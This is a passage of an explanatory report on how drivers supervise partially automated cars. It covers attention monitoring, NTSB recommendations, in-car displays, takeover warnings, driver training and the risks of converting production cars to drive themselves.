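Regulation 171 defines driver disengagement as an inability to perceive, plan or decide safely, but its introduction states that monitoring systems check for physical signs and cannot yet assess "cognitive disengagement" directly. This limitation is ETSC's main objection to hands-free driving, where checking where the driver is looking becomes the chief safeguard.

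One alternative is to give the driver something to do, which the NTSB calls "engagement by design" and considers a stronger approach than warnings. It cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that let the driver share the steering. These systems hold the middle of the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more involved because they can feel the imprecision. This benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel, which excludes the hands-free modes that carmakers are now promoting.

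In IIHS ratings, a system loses points if its lane centring switches off whenever the driver steers within the lane, because drivers then learn to leave the wheel alone. In the 2024 tests, only Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems had lane centring that switched off this way.

### What the NTSB has asked for

The NTSB has been asking for better monitoring since 2017, when it told six carmakers after the Williston crash to find a more effective method than measuring steering torque. It now rates five of their responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable, but its account of the Ford crashes does not name the carmaker with the unacceptable response. Ford was not among the six because it did not yet sell partial automation.

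In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring systems together, and asked NHTSA to make it compulsory. SAE never replied to the NTSB. In 2025 NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest, but that the agency had enough expertise to write a standard alone. NHTSA presented some early research that November but has not yet proposed a rule.

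The Ford crashes led to a more specific request. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require three things of the monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and asked Ford to build the same three into its new vehicles:

- warnings about short glances that add up over a longer period
- the ability to tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it
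- first and later alerts timed to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible

The letters asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July. Ford had already promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The NTSB cannot compel either of them to act, so unless NHTSA writes a rule, American carmakers can keep choosing their own limits.

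## What should the car tell its driver, and when?

An attention alert can make a driver look up, but it does not show whether the car has detected a stopped vehicle ahead. The software has information that would help, but the carmaker has to choose which parts to show and how early, and looking at a display takes the driver's eyes off the road.

### Four kinds of information

| Information | Example | Step of supervision it helps most |
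|---|---|---|
| Mode: which functions are on | "Steering on standby" | Understand, because it shows which tasks are the driver's |
| Detections: what the car has found | A box around each vehicle and pedestrian | Notice |
| Plan: what the car is about to do | A line along its intended path | Understand, then decide |
| Confidence: how sure the car is | A gauge that drops in fog | Notice, because the driver knows when to watch more closely |

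The current mode should be the easiest thing to tell the driver correctly, since the car's software tracks which functions are on. Bauchwitz and Cummings point out that systems can differ in how clearly they show the driver their true state. When BlueCruise goes to standby, for example, the display shows the change correctly, but no sound alerts the driver to it. A short tone whenever a function stops would help, though it would add to the sounds that drivers learn to ignore.

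An explanation after the event, such as a message that the car braked for a cyclist, comes too late to help with any of the four steps and at best prepares the driver for the next cyclist. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given before and after an automated car acted. People trusted and preferred the car more when the explanation came first, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ between the two timings.

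### A test with silent failures

Wang and colleagues tested displays of the car's detections and plans during silent failures, when the car gives no other warning. Their 48 drivers, all familiar with partial automation, supervised a simulated car in a town. A head-up display drew graphics onto their view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw a green line marking its planned path for the next three to five seconds, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half the drivers drove by day and half at night.

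Each driver encountered six silent failures. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved hidden ones. During a failure, the hazard had no box, the green line ran through it, or both. After each event, drivers rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the car. Awareness averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7, while trust averaged 46 and ranged from 0 to 91.

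| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

Adding the path to the boxes made awareness worse, by 0.45 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too cluttered.

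Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures. Darkness and hidden hazards made by far the largest difference. Drivers had 0.6 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds less with hidden hazards than with visible ones. In the statistical model, darkness cut the odds of taking over in time by a factor of about 15, which would lower a 95% chance of success to 56%.

The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. But with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A further analysis suggested that the displays had an indirect effect. In that analysis, all three raised drivers' awareness, the boxes most, and more aware drivers were more likely to take over.

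A weak point in that analysis is that drivers rated their awareness after the event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well remember having been alert. Brain recordings give the ratings some support, as drivers with higher scores showed more of the activity that accompanies visual attention, but the link was weak. The drivers had also practised on a failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive, so they had much more reason to study the display than an owner who has driven for months without a failure.

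### When trust rises more than awareness

Drivers trusted the car most with the combined display, which raised trust by about 0.8 standard deviations but awareness by less than 0.2. The boxes alone raised awareness by about 0.7.

A driver who trusts the car more will probably watch it less, so a display that raises trust without raising awareness makes supervision worse while making the driver feel better informed. Showing the car's planned path is especially likely to do this, because a smooth line down the middle of the lane makes the car look competent whether or not the lane is clear. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a study in which showing the planned path raised trust and showing the predicted paths of other road users raised mental load.

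Some designers nevertheless treat trust as the goal. *What's Happening* (2025) describes an interface that explains a self-driving car's actions through maps, text and a language model. Its main reported success is that passengers' trust rose, by more than 30% in ordinary conditions. Raising trust may be a reasonable aim for passengers, who have no part in the driving, but for a supervisor it is an improvement only if they trusted the car too little before.

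### A missed object is a gap on the screen

Detection boxes come from the same perception system that drives the car, so better graphics cannot reveal a hazard the software has missed. If it misses a stopped vehicle, the only sign is a missing box. To use that sign, the driver must see the vehicle, see that it has no box and conclude that the car will not brake. A driver who does this has already noticed the hazard, but the missing box helps them understand that there is no reason to wait and see whether the car will brake.

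Drivers can most easily check what the car has detected when a box appears over the real vehicle on the windscreen. With a display on the instrument panel, the driver has to look down and back up. The panel also shows the same empty lane whether the road is clear or the car has missed something.

A symbol can even mislead the driver. Shortly before the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's software was tracking a car in the next lane as its lead vehicle. A driver who saw a "vehicle ahead" symbol then could have thought it referred to the stopped car.

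Showing the driver the car's planned path solves part of the problem, because the omission becomes visible as a line running straight through a parked car. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) summarises a simulator study of displays with trajectory pointers, which mark where the car is heading. The displays reduced collisions by 56% to 90%, a much clearer benefit than Wang and colleagues found. Drivers had their hands on the wheel an average of 4.02 seconds before the collision point with one design and 2.20 seconds with another. At 70 mph, a car travels 57 metres in the extra time, slightly more than it needs for a full emergency stop.

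The line has to be long enough for the car's speed. At 70 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must notice a stopped vehicle while it is still at least 3.1 seconds away. A line that covers the next three seconds would reach the vehicle just too late, and one that covers five seconds would give the driver less than two seconds to notice the conflict. A line that is long enough in town may need to reach twice as far on a motorway.

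### How sure is the car?

A display of the system's confidence could get drivers to watch more closely before anything has gone wrong. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested one on 34 people in a simulator at Loughborough University. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. For one group, the instrument panel showed the display, an animated heartbeat. As fog cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to 91, the heartbeat rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute.

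At the end of the drive, the car approached a stopped vehicle in thick fog and issued a takeover request seven seconds before the collision. The fog would hide the vehicle until it was about three seconds away, so drivers had to respond before they could see the reason for the request.

| Measure | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 2.1 s | 2.4 s (not a significant difference) |
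| Smallest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The group with the heartbeat did not respond significantly sooner, but they took over more safely and steered more gently. Unlike the other group, they had already shifted their attention from the tablet to the road as the fog thickened. Their trust also fell and rose with visibility, while the other group's stayed much the same.

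The display took up 12% of drivers' gaze in the period before the takeover request, and drivers rated the drive as more effortful with it. Kunze (2019) reports in his doctoral thesis that a version designed for peripheral vision needed fewer glances and less effort.

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* reports that a simple human-like symbol raised trust in one earlier study, while abstract bars lowered it in another, by Helldin and colleagues. But drivers who saw the bars took control sooner, so the lower trust did not mean the display had failed.

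The more serious limitation is that the Loughborough researchers set the heartbeat to match the actual fog. A real car has to estimate its own reliability, and in several of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras were performing poorly. A confidence display also cannot help when the software makes an error without registering any uncertainty. In Philadelphia, the Ford recorded no vehicle ahead for about a second, rather than an uncertain detection.

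### How early should a takeover request come?

A car can issue a takeover request only when it detects that it is reaching a limit. Most research on these requests concerns Level 3, but a distracted Level 2 driver has much the same needs.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and measures takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis in the review, covering 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another study, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

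A minority of drivers are much slower than average. *Information Presentation in Takeover Requests* (2021) notes that carmakers have reported average times of 0.84 to 3.06 seconds but maximums of up to 21 seconds.

The first touch of the controls is also only the start, because the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore split the warning time in two:

warning time = takeover time + buffer

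They calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds from the warning times that individual studies recommended, and add it to an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total of about 8.7 seconds may be too low. In eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those studies could not have shown whether a longer warning would be better.

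At 70 mph, a car covers 271 metres in 8.7 seconds. If its sensors can pick out a stopped vehicle only within 150 metres, as in the Ford crash records, it can give the driver at most 4.8 seconds of warning. Takeover requests therefore suit limits the car can predict from its map, such as the end of the mapped highway or an approaching interchange. When the car detects an obstacle late, braking at once is more useful than asking the driver to brake.

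Requests can also come too early. Drivers who see no reason for a request may take it for a false alarm, and beyond a certain point extra time adds little safety. Drivers also tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. In one study, people responded after 2.1 seconds when they had 3 seconds, and after 3.5 seconds when they had 11.

One compromise is to warn in two stages. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, showed 60 people simulated drives online, some with a preparatory alert that the car was becoming uncertain. With the alert, people said they felt better prepared and better understood why the car asked them to take over. But these ratings don't show whether the alert would improve their driving.

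### Cars that talk

Drivers can listen to speech while keeping their eyes on the road, and language models can now tailor it to the situation. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a conversational agent with 40 people in an automated car on a test track. The agent checked in with them and tried to draw their attention back to their surroundings. Video, sleepiness ratings and interviews suggested that it helped them stay alert, but none of these measures how well a driver responds to a hazard.

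Talking more is not necessarily better. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested two kinds of voice with 41 passengers in a simulated driverless car. One announced every event as it happened. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone. Passengers found the selective voice much less intrusive and trusted the car just as much.

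A supervisor who is watching the road has even less use for a running spoken commentary, because they can already see the pedestrian it describes. Speech is also slow, and at 70 mph the car travels 94 metres during a three-second sentence.

An explanation can also be wrong. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) found that the difficulty of the driving affected people's confidence in an automated car more when some of its explanations contained errors than when all were accurate. A language model that works from the software's list of objects will miss the same objects as the boxes do. If the software missed a car and the driver asked whether the lane was clear, the model would answer yes, fluently but wrongly. A model that examined the camera images might catch the missed car, but its answer would then be more useful to the braking system than to the driver.

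### The cost of showing errors

Detailed information also exposes mistakes that do not matter. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three short rides in a simulated driverless car that they could not take over. A voice described what was ahead and why the car was acting. On one ride it used vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user". On the other two it was specific but made mistakes, such as calling a car a van. One description in 22 was wrong on one of these rides, and half were wrong on the other. The car drove safely on all three rides.

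| Explanations (scores out of 7) | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Specific explanations did not make people feel safer than vague ones did, even when nearly all the specific ones were right. When half were wrong, people became significantly more anxious, although the driving was no worse.

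Mukherjee and colleagues cite this result as a complication for people supervising Level 2 cars. The comparison is limited, because anxiety only harms a passenger who cannot intervene, whereas a supervisor's urge to take over can be right. But these errors had no effect on the driving, and a supervisor who worries about every mislabelled van has less attention for a vehicle the display has not boxed. A display for supervisors could avoid much of this problem by marking obstacles without naming them.

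### Twelve seconds before a stopped car

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph under partial automation on a dry motorway at night. A vehicle without lights has broken down 376 metres ahead in the car's lane, and the software will not recognise it. Like Ford's, the car's cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, and at lower speeds it brakes at up to 3.5 m/s². The table sketches what a good interface would show on the windscreen, using features that researchers have mostly tested separately.

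| Time left | Distance | What the interface shows | What it gives the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | 376 m | Steering and speed control are on. A small symbol, lit whenever the car exceeds 65 mph, means "will not slow for stopped vehicles". | A reason to look for them |
| 7 s | 219 m | A car ahead swerves into the next lane and its box moves with it. A single tone sounds, and the car holds its speed. | A prompt to ask what that car was avoiding |
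| 6 s | 188 m | The planned path, drawn eight seconds ahead, runs through a dark shape that has no box. | Evidence that the car has not detected it |
| 4.5 s | 141 m | The path still shows no planned braking. | Confirmation, though waiting for it wastes time |
| 3.1 s | 97 m | Nothing new | The last chance to notice and still stop |
| 1.6 s | 50 m | Nothing new, or a warning that comes too late | Full braking must already have begun |

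A driver who recognises the problem with six seconds left and takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop by braking at about 3.5 m/s², no harder than the cruise control would. A driver who recognises it with only 3.1 seconds left must brake as hard as the tyres allow.

The interface never announces a stopped vehicle. It can show only the information the car has: its own speed rule, the other car's swerve and its own planned path straight ahead. The swerve is the most valuable of these because it comes from a driver who has seen the obstacle. It is also the hardest to use well. Cars change lanes constantly, so the tone would have to be limited to abrupt moves, and even then it would often give false alarms. The speed symbol is always correct, but on a motorway it would be lit for hours, and a driver who has never learned what it means will get nothing from it.

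## What do drivers need to be taught, and does training work?

Many drivers cannot read the symbols their car shows. In an IIHS survey, reported in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) questioned US owners of cars with partial automation. To take part, owners had to look at a picture of the dashboard display and point out the set speed, the sign that the car had detected a vehicle ahead, and the sign that it was helping to steer. About half of the people who reached this test failed it, though some of them may have claimed a system they did not own. Even so, the 1,260 owners who completed the survey probably knew more than the average owner.

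### What owners believe about their cars

Mueller and colleagues asked these owners how long their system let them drive with no hands on the wheel. The table compares the design of each system with what its owners thought and did.

| System | Designed for long hands-free driving? | Owners who thought it allowed 30 seconds or more | Owners who drove hands-free at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
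| Tesla Autopilot | No | 45% | 81% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 38% | 66% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes, on certain highways | 47% | 77% |
| GM Super Cruise | Yes, on certain highways | 34% | 74% |

About four in ten owners of the hands-on systems thought they could drive hands-free for long periods, about the same share as among owners of the hands-free systems. Owners' beliefs therefore had almost no relation to what their cars allowed. Wrongly believing that a car can be driven hands-free is the more serious mistake, since a GM owner who needlessly holds the wheel loses only some convenience.

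The owners were just as unsure about steering. At the time, lane centring in the Tesla and GM cars switched off when the driver steered within the lane, but most owners of every brand thought theirs stayed on. In a Tesla, that mistake could leave neither the driver nor the system steering.

Some owners go further and treat the car as self-driving. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, in which 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable doing so, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist.

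Owning the car does not reliably correct such beliefs. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023) concludes that ownership may raise drivers' confidence in their knowledge without raising the knowledge itself. (The foundation is a research charity that the AAA's motoring clubs help to fund.)

### What the usual sources leave out

Drivers who want to learn can turn to the manual, the dealer or the internet. Ford's manual for the Mach-E warns about unlit vehicles at night but doesn't mention that the cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Someone who had read every page would still have no reason to worry about a broken-down van in daylight. The omission is unfortunate because this limit is much easier to teach than most: it fits in one sentence, and the driver can check it against the speedometer.

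Drivers can't depend on dealers to teach them about these systems. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) cites interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston, many of whom gave inadequate or wrong information about safety-critical systems.

Users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) mostly learn from each other. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 of them between March and July 2024, and ten said they got information from YouTube. One said that FSD comes with no instruction booklet, and another learned by watching her husband use it. Other users' posts and videos warned some of them about phantom braking and awkward merges before they encountered them. But people who post videos don't have to cover everything, and an old video may show software that Tesla has since replaced.

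### The same car under two names

Singer and Jenness tested how much a driver's introduction to a system matters. They taught 90 drivers who had never used partial automation to use the same car, a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise and its badges covered. Half learned that the system was called "DriveAssist", from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive", from material that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save. Both versions contained the same essential safety information and no false statements. Each driver then used the system for about 31 miles on a Maryland motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

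| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew, after the drive, that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Knew, after the drive, that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

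Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was also more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, including one with a deer walking towards the lane. After half an hour of smooth driving, the groups differed significantly in only three of the eight. The DriveAssist group had become more confident despite its more careful introduction, while the AutonoDrive group had barely changed. The share of DriveAssist drivers who thought the car would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%, although the car would not have slowed down.

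The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the name, because the AutonoDrive video also had a livelier narrator and showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. An IIHS survey described in InsideEVs' *IIHS* comes closer to isolating the name, because its questions named the systems but not the carmakers. With "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for "ProPILOT Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise", the only one of the three designed for hands-free driving. But Autopilot was already famous, so people may have been answering from what they had heard about Tesla.

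Advertising probably adds to the effect. In a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, two-thirds thought advertising overstated what these systems can do (Reuters, *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds*, 2026). Brembo, a brake maker, paid for the survey.

Overselling can also hurt the carmaker. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people each read an accurate, overstated or understated description of adaptive cruise control and then used it three times over six weeks. Those who read the overstated description began with high trust in the system, but their trust fell as they drove and ended up the lowest of the three groups.

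### Guide, video or demonstration

Singer and Jenness also varied the teaching method. A third of the drivers read a glossy guide, a third watched a video of about seven minutes, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a motorway.

People found the demonstration more useful than the video for learning to switch the system on, but it did not make them more careful. Those given the demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals for 79% of the drive, compared with 58% for those who had read the guide and 49% for those who had watched the video. In the demonstration group, 70% had learned that the car will steer only on limited-access highways, compared with 97% of the others.

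Towards the end of the mapped road, the car handed back control without advance notice, using beeps and a flashing red light on the steering wheel. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to grasp the wheel, but the slowest took 12 seconds, in which a car at 60 mph covers 322 metres. Those who had seen the demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds. The road was fairly straight and clear, so they may have seen no need to hurry. The researcher also prompted anyone who took too long.

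The demonstration showed a system working well while the learner watched. This is roughly what happens on a dealer's test drive, and it may build confidence more than it teaches drivers to supervise the system.

### Better answers or better driving?

Training usually improves drivers' scores on tests of what they know about assistance systems. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* covers two experiments that compared training of different content, style and mode, including practice with the systems in a real car on a closed course. Drivers answered questions before and after training, then drove a simulator through situations that the systems could not handle. Every kind of training generally made their knowledge more accurate (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025).

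But it is not enough for drivers to know that they must supervise the car. After their training, 88 of the 90 drivers in Maryland correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. They still differed in what they did with their hands and feet, and in what they expected of the car, according to which material they had seen. The drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had also all been told that they must supervise.

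Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez have looked for a lesson that changes how people drive. A limitation-focused lesson describes situations in which the system may not work, and a responsibility-focused lesson explains what the driver has to do while the system is on. In her doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, DeGuzman (2023) argues that teaching every limitation may be impractical because there are too many to learn and remember. She also found in a survey that among drivers who had already used such systems, knowing more about the limits had no significant effect on how much they trusted the systems or intended to rely on them.

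*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) found no difference between the two lessons in people's knowledge or in how much they intended to rely on the systems. Both lessons lowered people's trust in situations where the systems may not work.

In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), 47 people drove a simulator with partial automation and attention monitoring, and faced eight events in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision. Drivers who had taken the responsibility-focused lesson did better than drivers with no training, but those who had taken the limitation-focused lesson did not. The training had an added benefit in events it had covered.

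With about 16 drivers in each group, the simulator study could easily have missed a modest benefit from teaching limitations, and the added benefit for familiar events suggests that specific examples help. The AAA Foundation's 2023 study recommends putting limitations first, but it based that advice on a test of knowledge. The simulator study measured drivers' behavior, which is the better guide to safety.

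### Lessons that fade

Most experiments measure drivers soon after the lesson. Singer and Jenness describe an exception, in which Beggiato and colleagues (2015) taught 15 people how adaptive cruise control works and then had them drive the same route ten times over two months. Their learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. They tended to forget limits of the system that they had learned about but never encountered on the road.

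This is a problem because the most dangerous limits are often the rarest, and a driver can easily go months without encountering one. By then the driver may have forgotten the lesson, so something other than experience has to provide the reminder.

Drivers could be given refresher training or messages in the car. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025), from Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, examines short in-car texts that remind drivers of their responsibility, as well as more meaningful system names.

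### A learner driver that keeps changing

Experience teaches drivers how their own car behaves. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 FSD users who had each used the system for at least six months. Fifteen used it for nearly all of their driving. For several, supervising the car felt like watching another person drive. One called it "babysitting". Another said he had to follow both the traffic and the car's response to it, as if there were "almost 2 sets of drivers". A military officer who had monitored aircraft systems said he was always watching for the car to make a mistake.

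Over time, many drivers learned where the system worked well, such as on long motorway trips, and used it mainly there. Some practised driving manually to maintain their skills. A few pressed the accelerator when the car hesitated at a junction.

One driver said that even at junctions he knew well, the car behaved the same way about 98 times in 100 and then did something different. If a car makes a mistake on 2% of its passes through a junction, a driver has a 36% chance of seeing none in 50 passes. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 2%, the driver would need about 150 passes without a mistake, which would take two and a half months at two passes a day.

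A software update can make this knowledge obsolete. One driver said that after each update he had to rebuild his trust and relearn what the car could do. Updates also brought improvements, such as less frequent phantom braking, but even an improvement makes old experience less reliable. If a new version arrives every few weeks, the driver in the example never reaches 150 passes with the same software.

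Mukherjee and colleagues recruited most of these drivers through online Tesla communities and personal contacts, so they are probably more enthusiastic and better informed than most. Still, one admitted that he had briefly fallen asleep on the highway.

### What a course should contain

The table sets out a short course for an ordinary buyer. No study has tested the whole course.

| Lesson | What the driver would learn | Has anyone tested it? |
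|---|---|---|
| The driver's role | Brake and steer when you would without the automation | Yes. A similar lesson improved driving in one simulator study. |
| Operating conditions | The roads, speeds and weather the system is for, and any firm limits such as 65 mph | Yes. It improves knowledge, but has not clearly improved driving. |
| Failures without a warning | Silence does not mean that the car has seen the hazard, and some braking may not be enough | Barely. In the 1995 simulator study, half the drivers crashed despite having read about the limit. |
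| Early cues | Cars ahead that swerve, hazard lights, glare, or braking that has not begun by the usual point | Little, for partial automation. |
| Surprise failures | Taking over when the system fails unannounced, in a simulator or on a closed course | Indirectly, in experiments that were not about training. |
| Relearning after updates | What has changed, and to treat familiar roads as new for a while | No. The case rests on interviews. |

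Training should start with the driver's role, because that has the best evidence and because one rule covers failures that the maker never listed. For example, a driver who brakes for a stopped car at the usual point does not need to know about Ford's 65 mph rule. Training can then cover three or four firm limits of the particular car, so that the driver knows when to watch more closely.

Practice with surprise failures is the most promising of the lightly tested items. In Mahr and colleagues' simulator, a single obstacle that the system missed made drivers look for obstacles themselves again. A written warning about rare hazards had no significant effect in the dashcam experiments. Nobody has shown how long the effect of a surprise failure lasts once drivers return to months of driving in which the system works faultlessly. Staging a failure safely also requires a simulator or a closed course,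 which is easier to arrange for employed safety operators than for everyone who buys a car.

### Should safety depend on training?

Most drivers will never take such a course. People borrow cars, rent them and buy them second-hand, so even thorough lessons at dealerships would miss many of the people who supervise the system. Critics of training can fairly argue that carmakers should design for drivers who have learned nothing about the system, and that a warning in a manual mainly helps the carmaker blame the driver when something goes wrong.

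The survey by Mueller and colleagues supports this argument. They showed owners a video in which a pickup with a trailer weaves in and out of the next lane. Owners of Fords and Nissans, whose lane centring stays on while the driver steers, were 48% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would pass it with no hands on the wheel. Few in either group said this, only 3% to 7% of Ford and Nissan owners and 9% to 11% of Tesla and GM owners. Most owners of all four brands had the same belief about how their system responded to steering, so the design seems to have shaped their habits without their understanding it. IIHS suggests that drivers hesitate to steer if they then have to keep switching the system back on. However, the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and people who choose different brands may also differ in other ways.

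Better design will not reach the millions of cars already on the road, whose sensors will stay as they are. Their drivers need to know the systems' limits, and telling them takes little effort. Explaining a good design can also make drivers more willing to accept it. In the 2022 IIHS survey, a slim majority of Autopilot and Super Cruise users who had been locked out of the automation found it irritating. After the researchers explained the purpose of a lockout, most respondents agreed that it would make them feel safer.

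Training is worth having as a supplement, but a carmaker should not count on it when deciding whether a system is safe to sell. The evidence that training improves driving comes from small simulator studies, and none of it shows that training reduces crashes.

There are few formal requirements for driver training. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a regulatory system that lets carmakers sell Level 2 automation with no training requirement. In 2024 anyone could subscribe to FSD and start using it immediately. Czupi and Shi note that international approval rules focus heavily on the technology, while researchers have paid less attention to how users learn their role.

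Most current efforts to teach drivers about these systems are voluntary. The National Academies' *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education and Outreach* (2025) covers guidance for people who deliver such training in the United States. In Europe, MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), a report for the FIA, calls for measures to help drivers understand the uses and limits of their systems. Its survey of almost 13,500 people found that Danish drivers were more familiar with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, used them more and complained less. The report mentions several possible reasons, including active publicity by a Danish motoring organisation, good roads and the kinds of car Danes drive.

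A regulator could require a short quiz before a car first enables its automation. In the Maryland experiment, nearly every driver would have passed a quiz on whether they had to pay attention, but their answers differed when the researchers asked what the car would do in a particular situation. This suggests that a useful quiz would ask drivers about specific situations, such as what their car will do when it approaches a stationary vehicle at 70 mph.

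## What changes when a production car is converted to drive itself?

A converted vehicle is a production car with added computers, sensors or software that let it drive itself. Often one company built the car and another built the automation, so neither may know every way the two can interfere with each other. Supervision also changes, because the person in the driver's seat has to expect a failure on any trip. Developers put unfinished systems on public roads partly to find out where they fail.

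The best-documented conversion is a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group turned into a test car. In 2018 it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the car and the crash.

### How a conversion works

Uber's car illustrates the main steps:

- **Sensors.** Uber added a lidar on the roof, eight radars, eleven cameras and twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors, which together covered every direction.
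- **Computers and maps.** The third row of seats came out to make room for the computers. The automation could start only on routes that Uber had already mapped in detail.
- **Control of the car.** Cars with cruise control and lane centring already steer and brake in response to messages on their internal network, and an added computer can send similar messages. In a car without such controls, the converter has to add motors that turn the steering column and push the pedals.
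- **Limits on commands.** Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², although the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. It also capped how quickly the braking could build up.
- **Taking back control.** Braking, steering, accelerating, pushing down a red knob or unfastening the seat belt ended the automation at once.

The operator can correct a fault elsewhere in the car only if the stop button and takeover functions work. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman therefore says they should all meet ISO 26262, the safety standard for malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, even if the rest of the prototype does not.

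SAE International's *J3018* (2020), the industry's guidance for testing prototypes on public roads, also recommends that developers analyse how each connection between new and original equipment could fail. They should confirm that the added modules do not interfere with the car's own systems.

### Test cars, kits and ride services

Owners can also convert a car at home. Openpilot, from comma.ai, adds partial automation rather than self-driving. It runs on a device with its own camera and connects to the car's internal network through an adapter. Chen and colleagues report that it supports more than 300 car models and that its more than 10,000 users have driven over 100 million miles with it.

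Tesla's ride service uses the car's existing sensors with different software. It began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Someone in that seat can notice a hazard, understand it and decide what to do, but has no brake pedal or steering wheel.

Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE's organisation, defines the operator of a test car as someone who can brake, accelerate, steer and change gear from inside the vehicle (AVSC, 2019). California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January 2026 draft of state rules, likewise places the test driver in the driver's seat.

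When nobody from the company is in the car, people elsewhere help operate it. The California DMV draft distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. In August 2026 the consortium published AVSC (2026), its guidance on training remote assistants.

### New ways to fail

Chen and colleagues note that some converted cars may lose their factory emergency braking entirely while the added automation is on. If the factory braking stays on, it and the added automation may send the brakes different commands, and something has to determine which command takes effect.

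Safety functions can interfere with one another even when each works well alone. In one set of simulations, Chen and colleagues introduced errors into openpilot's estimates of both distance and steering. They simulated the driver with a simple program that reacted after 2.5 seconds.

| Protection in use | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver alone | 69% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 38% |
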